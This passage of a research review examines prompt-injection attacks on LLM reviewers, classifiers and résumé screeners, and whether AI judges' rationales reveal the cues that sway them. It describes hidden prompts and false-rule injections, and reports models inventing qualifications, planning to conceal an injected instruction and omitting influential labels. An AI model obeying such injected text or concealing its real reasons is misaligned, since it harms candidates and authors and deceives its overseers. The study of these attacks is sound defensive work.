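These attacks can seem more effective than they are when the judge already favours acceptance. In a small test reported in *Publish to Perish*, GPT-4o wrote a positive review but ignored the hidden request to leave out negatives, and it had given very high ratings without the hidden text too. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple hidden prompts could raise acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but also that many models favoured acceptance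 more than 95% of the time anyway, so an attack could raise those models' rates by less than five percentage points.

The reviewer's own prompt can also affect whether a hidden prompt works. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary, includes an informal test in which hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review.

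Newer models are often more resistant. In a technical report from the Wharton business school, hidden prompts raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average but usually changed frontier models' scores very little. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as some placements of the prompt in longer papers shifted its scores by more than 10 points.

#### Scores and criticisms measured separately

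Two studies measured the text of the review as well as the score. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The average rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10 with the request. Random variation is unlikely to explain a shift of that size over so many papers.

The hidden request hardly changed the topics of the comments. Zhu and colleagues sorted the strengths and weaknesses into eight themes, such as novelty and clarity, and compared how often each theme came up. Their measure of difference is zero when two sets of reviews have the same mix of themes. It was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses between reviews with and without the hidden request, compared with 0.031 and 0.043 between human reviews and ordinary GPT-5-mini reviews.

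Themes are too coarse a measure to show that the rationale stayed the same when the verdict changed. "The missing baselines undermine the main claim" and "a few more baselines would be welcome" would both count as comments on the experiments, so a hidden request could soften every criticism without affecting the mix of themes.

Zhu and colleagues then targeted the score and the criticisms separately. GPT-5-mini never gave a rating of 10 in the ordinary reviews, but it gave one to 30% of the papers when hidden text asked for it. Another hidden text asked for only one weakness, which cut the list of criticisms to one in 30% of reviews. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the top rating in nearly 57% of cases and listed only one weakness in up to 81%. The reported success rates cover only each attack's own target, so it is unclear whether reviews with a single weakness also had higher ratings.

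In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models and 898 papers. For papers that a model had originally scored below 8, they counted how often the score rose and how often the number of listed weaknesses fell. The table shows some of their results for papers from the ICLR 2023 conference.

| Model | Score rose | Fewer weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
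| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.0% | 32.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 13.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 33.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude from results like Claude-Haiku-4.5's that a model can keep its score and still write a less critical review. The numbers are weak evidence for this, because the study gives no figures for repeat reviews of unchanged papers. If the number of weaknesses listed varied a little between runs, perhaps a third of papers would get fewer, a third the same number and a third more, which is close to what the table shows for the resistant models.

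In a further test, on Gemini-3-Flash, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with five hidden requests. Depending on the request, the share of papers with a higher score ranged from 36.7% to 100%, while the share with fewer weaknesses ranged only from 27.8% to 36.7%. Even the request to leave out all negatives produced fewer weaknesses for just 36.7% of papers. The test covered fewer than 100 papers, so small differences mean little, but the wording of the request had a large effect on scores and very little on the number of weaknesses.

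The results are better evidence of the opposite mismatch, in which the score rises but the criticism stays. For GPT-4o-mini, 91.9% of scores rose and 21.1% of reviews listed fewer weaknesses, so at least 70.8% of papers (the difference) got a higher score with no fewer weaknesses listed. A reader might notice the mismatch, although the criticisms could have become milder.

### A false rule for the decision

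Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, studied inserted text that gives the model a false rule for its existing task. Unlike the hidden requests above, this text contains no open request for a result. In their example, text inside an email says that only emails with active links now count as spam. The email filter still sorts spam from ordinary mail, but it lets through a spam message that contains no link.

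The paper defines the attack as one that changes the label while leaving the trusted instruction unchanged and giving no direct command to choose a label or switch tasks. The inserted rules are plausible because much spam contains links, but they make links a requirement for spam, and the message being judged does not meet this requirement. The full attack then adds fabricated reasoning that applies the rules to the message and reaches the wrong label.

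#### What the classifiers did

Liu and colleagues tested three tasks: classifying 1,000 comments as toxic or not, 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and 1,000 emails as spam or not. They counted an attack as successful when the model changed a label it had got right without the attack. These are their results without any defense.

| Model and inserted text | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Spam |
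|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two rules with fabricated reasoning | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, rules without the reasoning | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, two rules with fabricated reasoning | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, rules without the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |

Removing the fabricated reasoning made the attack much weaker, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this reasoning is critical to the attack. But the reasoning ends by naming the wrong label, so removing it takes out an explicit answer as well as the argument for it. Removing it also shortens the inserted text from an average of about 200 tokens to 55. Testing a version with the full argument but no stated conclusion would show how much the argument contributes.

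The results without the reasoning are therefore the better measure of a false rule's effect alone, and they are still high. Extra length does not seem to explain them for Qwen3-4B, because another attack of about 49 tokens changed at most 0.3% of that model's labels.

Another comparison suggests that the models often did not check the rules against the message. Liu and colleagues kept the fabricated reasoning but picked the rules at random, instead of choosing ones the message failed. The message would have failed some of them by chance, but in other cases the reasoning would have contradicted the message. Qwen3-4B still changed 89.7% of its correct labels on spam, almost as many as with the chosen rules. On film reviews, the rate fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, so the choice of rules mattered much more there.

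The output can otherwise look normal. In a separate test on spam, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B an extra instruction, such as to answer in a particular format. The model followed three of the four extra instructions 98% of the time under the false-rule attack, but it followed each of them less than half the time under attacks that tried to replace the task.

These attacks also contain fewer commands for defenses to detect. The defenses StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the material it processes. The false-rule attack still changed 47% to 59% of correct labels under StruQ and 15% to 55% under SecAlign, depending on the task.

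#### From classifiers to judges

None of these models was scoring or comparing answers. Their setup carries over most directly to LLM judges, which also receive trusted criteria and untrusted material in one input. A judge's criteria are often vaguer than the definition of spam. For example, a rubric may ask for "completeness" without defining it, so text inside an answer could supply a definition that favors that answer.

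Other differences make the results hard to transfer to judges. Flipping a label between two options is a different task from moving a score from 4 to 9. In a comparison, the attacker needs a rule that favours their own answer over one they may not have seen. The judge also assesses the answer containing the inserted text, and might mark it down for including a strange paragraph about how to grade it. The success rates of 78% to 96% therefore do not measure how well the attack works on judges, but they are a good reason to test judges in the same way.

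#### A faithful rationale for the wrong verdict

Suppose the email filter explains its decision like this: "Not spam. Only emails with active links count as spam, and this one has none." If the filter did decide by that rule, the rationale is faithful, even though the rule is false and the verdict is wrong. The rationale would pass a test of faithfulness, and someone who took that as a sign of a sound decision would be misled.

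The same could happen with a judge. An answer might state that the best responses to medical questions are under 50 words. If the judge then prefers this answer "because it is under 50 words", the stated reason may be the real one, but the attacker supplied it.

A rationale that cites the false rule may still be unfaithful, because the model may have accepted the stated conclusion and copied the accompanying argument. The results for randomly chosen rules suggest that this can happen. An experimenter could test whether the model applied the rule or copied the conclusion by keeping the inserted rule and adding a link to the spam message. A filter that applies the rule should then call the message spam, while one that copies the conclusion should still let it through.

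Liu and colleagues measured only labels, so their success rates do not show how often a model would cite the false rule in its rationale. If the model left out the rule and praised the email's polite tone instead, its rationale would be unfaithful and much harder to catch. Protocols that make a judge tie its verdict to stated criteria and recorded evidence also offer little protection if the attacker wrote one of the criteria.

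### A dictated verdict with invented reasons

When the inserted text dictates the verdict, the judge has to produce reasons for a decision it did not reach by weighing the evidence. This can easily happen in hiring, because applicants write the material being judged and employers often want an explanation. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the model has to rank ten candidates, giving each rank first and then justifying it in two or three sentences. Job applicants have also hidden instructions in real résumés, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* as the first systematic study of the practice.

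Wirth's (2026) case study *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* shows what such invented reasons look like. Wirth asked two versions of the open model Qwen3 30B to choose one of three fictional candidates for a data science job in Mannheim, Germany, and to write a persuasive letter of recommendation. One version was standard, and the other wrote a reasoning trace first. Anika Sharma had a doctorate in computational linguistics and research experience. Michael Chen had a master's degree in data science. Jonas Becker had a business degree with a mediocre grade, basic knowledge of the database language SQL and a part-time job at a supermarket.

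The hidden text was in Becker's CV. The simple version told the model to choose him, play down the other candidates and not mention the instruction. The complex version also told it which arguments to make, such as presenting his supermarket job as logistics experience.

| Hidden text | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chooses Sharma | Chooses Sharma |
| Dictates the verdict | Chooses Becker and invents experience with Python | Chooses Becker for his native German and business degree |
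| Dictates the verdict and the arguments | Chooses Becker, uses most of the arguments but leaves out his grade | Chooses Becker, uses all the arguments and lets the word "reframed" slip into the letter |

#### Two ways of making up reasons

Under the simple attack, the standard model credited Becker with "proactive engagement" with Python and data visualization, neither of which his CV mentions. The letter also describes a career change, from sales to technical work, that never happened. Anyone who compared the letter with the CV could find these errors.

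The reasoning model's letter used mostly true facts but gave them too much weight. Becker is a native German speaker and has a business degree, so the letter presents him as the candidate who would fit in immediately and understand the company's needs. It ends with the claim that the other candidates are held back by "linguistic and strategic gaps", although Sharma's CV lists fluent German and the model's own reasoning trace included this. Wirth considers this use of mostly true facts more dangerous than the standard model's inventions because the reasoning model "did not falsify data", but that description is too generous given the claim about linguistic gaps.

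The letters written without an attack make the choice of argument look even more arbitrary. In those letters, the reasoning model praised Sharma because her fluent German would help her work with the team in Mannheim. With the hidden text in place, it cited the German language in favor of Becker. The same kind of evidence supported opposite verdicts, as in Zhao and Daumé's hotel example.

The reasoning trace reveals the hidden instruction, while the letter presents the choice as the result of a careful evaluation. The trace begins, "We are instructed to select Jonas Becker as the best fit". The model then lists ways to make him look good and finally checks that the letter does not mention the instruction. This is a clear case of post-hoc rationalization, which the model plans in the trace.

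Under the complex attack, most of the reasons came from the inserted text. The reasoning model defended Becker's grade as a "rejection of grade inflation", an argument that the standard model left out. It also wrote in its letter that his basic SQL was "reframed as" something more impressive, which revealed that it had been told to reframe his record. Wirth calls this "Meta-Cognitive Leakage" and suggests that the illogical instructions overloaded the model.

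#### Limits of the case study

Wirth collected one letter from each model in each condition, six in all. The models sample their words partly at random, so another run might have produced a different argument or no slip. Wirth presents the results as evidence of a possible risk and makes no claim about how often it occurs. The results also can't establish that reasoning models are generally better at inventing justifications, or that difficult instructions cause them to reveal the attack. The two versions of the model were trained differently, so the reasoning trace may not be the only relevant difference between them.

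Wirth asked for a persuasive letter, which encouraged one-sided writing. It might have been harder to hide how weak Becker was if the judge had had to list the strengths and weaknesses of all three candidates. Even without an attack, the standard model credited Sharma with data visualization experience that her CV does not mention. An invented qualification therefore shows that a letter is unreliable, but not that someone manipulated it.

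### What a reader could notice

Someone who sees only the score and the rationale has to look for contradictions. A paper with an excellent score and a full list of serious objections is worth checking, as is a letter that describes a skill as "reframed". These signs appear only when the attack is clumsy, because a hidden request that also removes the objections leaves a consistent review.

Comparing the judge's reasons with the rubric makes a false rule easier to spot, but only if the judge cites the rule. For example, "It is under 50 words" is a strange reason if the rubric never mentions length. Checking whether the reasons sound sensible is not enough, because the false rules in these attacks are designed to sound plausible.

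With the original documents, a reader could also catch the false claims about Becker's Python experience and Sharma's language gap. Checking the facts would not settle whether native German should count for more than a doctorate, because that is a matter of judgment and the rationale may contain no false statement about it. The hidden text would not be visible on screen, so to find it the reader would need to inspect the extracted text that the model received.

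The reasoning trace would have revealed both of Wirth's attacks on the reasoning model. However, many systems do not show the trace, and traces do not always include what influenced the model.

ICML's phrases are the hardest to notice from the rationale, because an ordinary phrase in a review looks suspicious only to someone who already knows to search for it.

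## Whether judges mention the irrelevant cues that change their verdicts

An ordinary label, such as a note that an expert wrote one of the answers, can change a judge's verdict even without a deliberate attack like hidden text. To find out whether the rationale mentions the label, researchers swap the labels on two answers and compare what the judge writes. In a 2026 test of six judges, some labels changed many verdicts, but most of the judges rarely or never mentioned the labels.

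### The label-swap test

The test applies the idea behind Turpin and colleagues' hint experiments to judging. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran an early version with two judges for a workshop. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended it to six judges and more kinds of label. With dates as the label, it works like this:

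1. The experimenter takes a question and two answers, and keeps the answers and their order fixed.
2. Two added sentences tell the judge that answer 1 dates from 2025 and answer 2 from 1950. Both dates are made up.
3. The judge chooses the better answer and gives a brief reason.
4. The experimenter swaps the dates and asks again.
5. If the choice changes, the experimenter records a verdict shift.
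6. The experimenter also checks whether each reason mentions the date.

Suppose a judge picks answer 1 when it has the 2025 label, "because it is clearer", and picks answer 2 when the label is moved to answer 2, "because it is more complete". Both reasons may be true of the answers, but neither explains why the verdict changed.

Marioriyad and colleagues use two measures. The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the labels changes the verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label, for example by calling one answer more current. If the shift rate is high and the acknowledgment rate is low, the rationales leave out a cue that influenced the verdicts.

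### What the six judges did

The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama3-70B. They compared 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit forum, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels gave the text's source (human, expert, language model or unknown), its date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The table shows some of the more informative results.

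| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | factual | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | stories | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | date | factual | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | date | stories | 29% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | education | stories | 74% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity | factual | −3% | 46% |

A positive number means the judge favoured the 2025 label for dates and the "educated" label for education. The −3% for ethnicity is a very slight preference for answers labelled as written by a white author.

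Most of the acknowledgment rates were close to zero. No judge mentioned the author's age when comparing stories, although Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 29% towards the older author. The judges also favoured texts labelled as human-written over texts labelled as written by a language model, but mentioned the source in at most 2% of rationales. Gender made little difference to the verdicts, and no judge mentioned it.

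Most mentions of the cues came from Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B. On factual answers, 57% of Qwen's rationales and 46% of Gemma's mentioned the date, while 76% and 58% mentioned the author's education. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are more likely than closed ones to mention cues. But Llama3-70B is also open-weight, and its rationales never mentioned the date, so the pattern may be specific to Qwen and Gemma.

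The acknowledgment rate also varied with the kind of text. Across all judges and labels, Marioriyad and colleagues report an average of 10% for factual answers and 2% for stories. Qwen3-235B preferred the 2025 label about as strongly in both cases, but it mentioned the date far less often when it judged stories. This may be because "more up to date" is a natural thing to say about a scientific explanation and an odd thing to say about a story.

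### Shifts in opposite directions cancel

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but the numbers they report measure something else. Of $N$ pairs, let $n_{\text{new}}$ be the number on which the judge chooses whichever answer has the 2025 label, and $n_{\text{old}}$ the number on which it chooses whichever has the 1950 label. On all other pairs, it chooses the same answer both times. The definition and the reported figure are then

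$$\text{defined} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}{N}, \qquad \text{reported} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

The reported figure is the net preference for one label, so verdicts that shift in opposite directions cancel.

*The Silent Judge* gives the underlying numbers for GPT-4o on factual answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The difference is 30, but the number of verdicts that changed could be anywhere from 30, all following the 2025 label, to 86, with 58 following the 2025 label and 28 following the 1950 label. The later paper gives the same two shifts for GPT-4o and dates, 30% and 16%, so it probably reuses these runs rather than independently confirming them.

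One advantage of the net figure is that random changes mostly cancel, since they should go both ways about equally often. A net shift of 30 points is therefore good evidence that the judge preferred the newer label. Even a split of 58 to 28 would be very unlikely if the changes didn't depend on which label was which.

A small net shift doesn't show that a judge ignored a cue, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3-235B's −3% for ethnicity could mean that three verdicts changed, or that 20 went one way and 23 the other.

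Chance could also produce some of the small differences between sources. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o preferred the human label to the language model label by four points on factual answers. Even if only four verdicts changed, all in favour of the human label, four random changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The ranking of human above language model above unknown rests partly on differences this small. However, all 12 differences in that study are in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them.

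#### Comparing with repeat runs

Neither study reports how often the judges changed their verdicts when the input stayed the same. The experimenters set the models to pick the most likely word each time, which reduces random variation but may not remove it.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often judges change their verdicts when no cue is added. They sent each original prompt twice, and the five 2026 judges in their study changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on pairs of answers to everyday user questions. To measure bias, they subtracted these changes from the changes that occurred when they added a cue.

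They also included a neutral label, "software engineer", for comparison. In typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, labels such as "refugee" or "female" changed no more verdicts than the neutral label did. Without that comparison, the changes could have looked like prejudice against particular groups.

### A mention is not always a reason

The acknowledgment rate has a different problem, because it covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. With 100 pairs and two runs each, Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales about factual answers with dates, and 114 of them (57%) mentioned the date. If the verdict changed for 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 of the rationales. Anywhere from none to all of those 64 could have mentioned the date, and the overall rate would still be 57%.

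A rate of zero avoids this problem, because if no rationale mentions the date, no rationale for a changed verdict does either. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are therefore more informative than those for Qwen3-235B. Rates just above zero are harder to interpret. For GPT-4o with the education cue on stories, the shift was 8% and the acknowledgment rate was 1.5%, or three rationales out of 200. If only eight verdicts changed and all three mentions were in those eight pairs, the rate among their 16 rationales would be 19%.

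The two papers also define a mention differently, and neither explains who or what did the counting. *The Silent Judge* counts a mention only if the judge gives the label as a reason for its verdict, while the later paper counts any explicit reference. Under the later paper's definition, "the author's ethnicity is irrelevant here" would count as a mention, and so might "the answer by the white author is clearer", where the label only identifies the answer.

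Mentioning a cue is not good evidence that a judge used it. This matters most for Qwen3-235B, which mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, though its verdicts showed almost no net preference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which is about reasoning models in general, uses a stricter standard. It counts only a stated commitment to act on the user's preference, not an acknowledgment alone.

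*Faithful or Fabricated?* uses the term "explanation drift" for changes in a judge's explanation when a cue changes. Drift is also separate from acknowledgment, because a rationale can change completely without naming the cue.

#### The verdict came first

Both studies prompted the judge to give its chosen answer and then "a brief explanation". They therefore tested only rationales written after the verdict, not what the judge would write if it had to reason first.

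The request for brevity may also have lowered the acknowledgment rate. A judge limited to one sentence might mention clarity and leave out the date, even if both affected its verdict. This is similar to Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an explanation may be incomplete rather than false. That defence is weaker here because, when the label changed the verdict, the rationale left out the one thing that made the difference. Someone checking GPT-4o's rationales would have found no sign of a preference for recent answers.

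### Counting mentions only where the decision changed

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoid two of these problems in a related setting. They had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decide on job, loan and university applications and write out their reasoning. Each application had two versions that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.

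They counted the changed decisions in each direction and used McNemar's test to check whether changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other by more than chance would explain. They then looked for mentions only in the pairs where the decision had changed. Giving a fact from the application as a reason counted as a mention, and so did dismissing it as "not a factor", but only repeating it did not.

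In one example, researchers added a sentence about religion to a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's high debt relative to income. It approved another version with the same debt and income, on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

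This is stronger evidence of an unmentioned influence than a low average over all responses. But it doesn't show how often models leave out such influences in general, because the method discards any feature that a model cites in more than 30% of the relevant responses. This rule excluded 83% of the model-feature combinations that have no reported bias in the results tables.

### Cues that sound like good reasons

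Judges mention some irrelevant cues in almost every rationale. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, but only one had source labels and citation markers. The right verdict was a tie. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

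When the version with citations won, nearly 100% of the rationales contained words about sources or citations. These judges also gave their verdicts first, so a rationale written after the verdict can still mention the cue.

However, the rationales often presented the citations as a merit, describing the winning answer as better supported or easier to verify, although both answers contained the same evidence. A reader would learn that the citations had influenced the judge, but might wrongly conclude that the winning answer had better evidence. These rationales would score very well on a count of acknowledgments despite being misleading.

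*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) distinguishes explicit from implicit biases in judges. A judge that openly favours answers with citations, even invented ones, is its example of explicit bias. When the bias is implicit, the cue affects the verdict but the judge does not mention it.

Judges may therefore mention a cue mainly when it sounds like a good reason. This would fit the label-swap results, in which Qwen3-235B often mentioned dates and education when judging factual answers but rarely when judging stories. A direct test would compare cues that change verdicts equally often but differ in how good they sound as reasons.

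Some of the labels may be relevant. An expert is more likely than an unknown author to get the facts right, so a judge that cannot check an answer might reasonably give some weight to a label describing its author. Even if that justifies changing the verdict, the rationale should mention the label, because it is part of the reason for the change.

### Judges that reason first

In Young's hint experiments, acknowledgments of the hints were much more common in reasoning traces than in answers. A judge's trace might likewise mention a label that its rationale leaves out.

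The most direct test so far found no sign that judges mention such cues, but it is weak evidence. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges classify responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the instructions also told the judge that the models under evaluation would be retrained or shut down if they scored low, or deployed to millions of users if they scored high. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote a reasoning trace. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its traces for keywords and found no mention of these consequences.

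A count of zero is surprising because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Many of the traces were about dangerous chemicals and other harmful material, so at least one of these words should have appeared by chance. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 verdicts from this judge with the added sentences, so some output may be missing. If the search ran on empty or incomplete traces, it would have found nothing regardless of what the judge wrote.

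The added sentences may also have had little effect on this judge. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses it called unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points across two benchmarks, but their detailed results for those benchmarks give average falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest single fall, from 33.1% to 23.3% on subtly harmful responses, may be partly due to chance. It was the largest of many comparisons, the model sampled its words partly at random, and the study did not include repeat runs. If the sentences barely affected the verdicts, their absence from the traces is weak evidence about whether the traces are faithful.

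### Newer judges

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges decide whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving files or fixing software. The judges could use tools to check the agents' work. The experimenters then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. Where the judge had originally been right, the false note reversed 11% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for gpt-oss-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7.

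In one example, the judge gave the note as its reason. An agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the migration appeared successful, but it failed the agent and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." This rationale seems faithful, and a reader could easily see what had gone wrong.

In another example, the judge had to check whether a research answer included the required links. One source appeared only as a page title with a footnote. Without the expert note, the judge accepted this because the reference "implies the URL". With the expert note, it rejected the answer because there was no actual link. The judge gave the same verdict in all three runs of each version. The reasoning that Brown and colleagues quote from the version with the note never mentions the expert, and the objection about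 the link sounds legitimate.

Fairly recent judges therefore give both kinds of rationale. Brown and colleagues do not report how common each kind of rationale is, and they chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of failure.

More recent judges may react less to labels. Lukassen and colleagues tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, they gave the worse answer the name of a strong model and the better answer the name of a weak one. In another, they told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. After accounting for verdicts that change between repeat runs anyway, neither cue clearly changed more than 5% of any judge's verdicts. Their prompt told the judges to ignore the assistants' names, and the prompt in the label-swap studies did not, so the instruction may partly explain the improvement.

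Other cues still affected these judges. They more often rejected the better answer when it had an emotional tone or an invented citation. Each judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict, but Lukassen and colleagues did not count how often the explanations mentioned the cue.

No published study appears to have repeated the label-swap test on the leading models of late 2026 and counted how often they acknowledge the labels. The zero acknowledgment rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku may not apply to current judges that reason before deciding, because those two models are much older and gave their verdicts first.

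## How rationales change when the verdict stays the same

Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often a rationale mentions a label. A label can also affect a rationale that never mentions it, even if the verdict stays the same, for instance by making the judge describe one text more warmly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to measure such changes by showing judges the same pairs of summaries under different labels. They report that judges substantially rewrote their rationales even where the verdict did not change. However, the number behind that finding is very hard to believe given the paper's own formula, and some of the other results contradict each other.

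### Five conditions for one pair of summaries

The judge reads a document and two summaries of it, says which summary is better or calls a tie, and then explains its choice in two to four sentences. Each summary can carry a label naming its source, either a language model ("LLM") or a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document ("TradML"). There are five conditions:

| Condition | Name in the paper | What the judge sees |
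|---|---|---|
| No labels | Blind | The two summaries alone |
| True labels | Truth | Each summary with its correct source |
| Inverted labels | Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Uninformative labels | Placebo | A badge that sounds credible but says nothing about quality |
| Inverted, then corrected | Reveal-After | Inverted labels, then the true ones, with a verdict each time |

The judges preferred the language model's summary to the extracted one in at least 97% of comparisons, probably because it was better, so real pairs of this kind would make a poor test. For most experiments, Tapwal and colleagues therefore had one language model write two paraphrases with the same content, and labelled one "LLM" and the other "TradML". When two people compared 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties. Since a language model wrote both paraphrases, "true labels" is only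 a name for one of the two ways of assigning the labels.

The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. Each made 1,000 comparisons per condition, writing its output by always picking the most likely next word. The paper also tests two prompting methods meant to keep judges to the evidence, but the results below are for the plain prompt.

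### Cue invariance in place of faithfulness

The paper first defines faithfulness with an equation. Let $X$ be the texts, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the rationale. The rationale is faithful if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

This means that for someone who already knows the texts, reading the rationale does not change the probability of any verdict. But a deterministic judge satisfies the equation whatever it writes, because the texts fully determine its verdict. The probability is already 0 or 1, and no rationale can change that. For example, a judge that always picked the longer summary and always claimed to have checked both against the Latin original would count as perfectly faithful.

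The definition can also penalize honest rationales. Suppose an experimenter randomly labels one of the two summaries "LLM", and the judge always chooses that summary. The rationale "Summary 2 is better because a language model wrote it" gives the real reason, but it violates the equation because it reveals the verdict. A rationale that doesn't reveal the verdict, such as "The better summary is clearer", satisfies the equation.

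Tapwal and colleagues do not use this definition in their tests, because nobody can observe or control all the evidence that might matter. They test cue invariance instead, which has two parts. With $C$ for the labels,

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here $\phi$ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as its wording. A judge is cue-invariant if changing the labels does not change its verdicts or the average value of $\phi$. An experimenter can check this without knowing the judge's real reasons.

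Cue invariance is a kind of robustness, and it differs from faithfulness. A judge can be cue-invariant but unfaithful if it ignores labels and invents the same reasons every time. It can also be faithful without being cue-invariant, if it follows a label and admits doing so. The paper calls cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. That is reasonable if "reliable" includes not being swayed by labels, but faithfulness does not require cue invariance.

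### What the labels did to the verdicts

The first four columns of numbers show how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge chose summary 1. With true labels, summary 1 is the one marked "LLM". The last column shows how often the judge changed its verdict when the inverted labels were corrected.

| Judge | No labels | True | Inverted | Uninformative | Revised after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
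| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The judges never called a tie in the first four conditions, although the prompt allowed it and people called more than 90% of the pairs ties. Without labels, the judges' choices split roughly evenly. Adding the true labels moved 29% to 49% of verdicts towards summary 1, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 pairs.

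The results for inverted labels are harder to understand. If the judges were following the labels, they should have switched to summary 2, which now had the "LLM" label, but three of the five have exactly the same counts as before. The paper's main text concludes that the plain judges hardly moved towards the inverted labels, while the appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring on the side that the labels favour.

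Which of these is right depends on what "summary 1" means in the counts. If it always means the same text, Mistral-7B chose the same 1,000 texts whichever labels they had. If it means whichever text had the "LLM" label, the label decided every verdict.

The published counts cannot settle which reading is right, but the corrections favour the second. Mistral-7B revised 76% of its verdicts when it saw the corrected labels. If it had already chosen summary 1 every time, it must have abandoned that summary just as the "LLM" label moved to it. If it had chosen summary 2, it followed the label to summary 1. However, Mistral-7B also chose summary 1 every time with the uninformative labels, which looks more like a pull towards summary 1 whenever any label is present.

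The revision rates also need a control, because a judge might change its verdict whenever it is asked again. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) included such controls for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when given the same prompt again and none when neutrally asked to reconsider, but 49% when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. If the five smaller judges were as stable when simply asked again, which nobody has checked, the corrected labels would account for nearly all the revisions.

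#### The anchoring ratio

Tapwal and colleagues summarize the effect of labels on verdicts with a ratio. They take the change in three shares relative to the condition without labels: verdicts for the summary the label favours ($\Delta_{\text{fav}}$), verdicts for the other summary ($\Delta_{\text{opp}}$) and ties ($\Delta_{\text{tie}}$). Only increases count:

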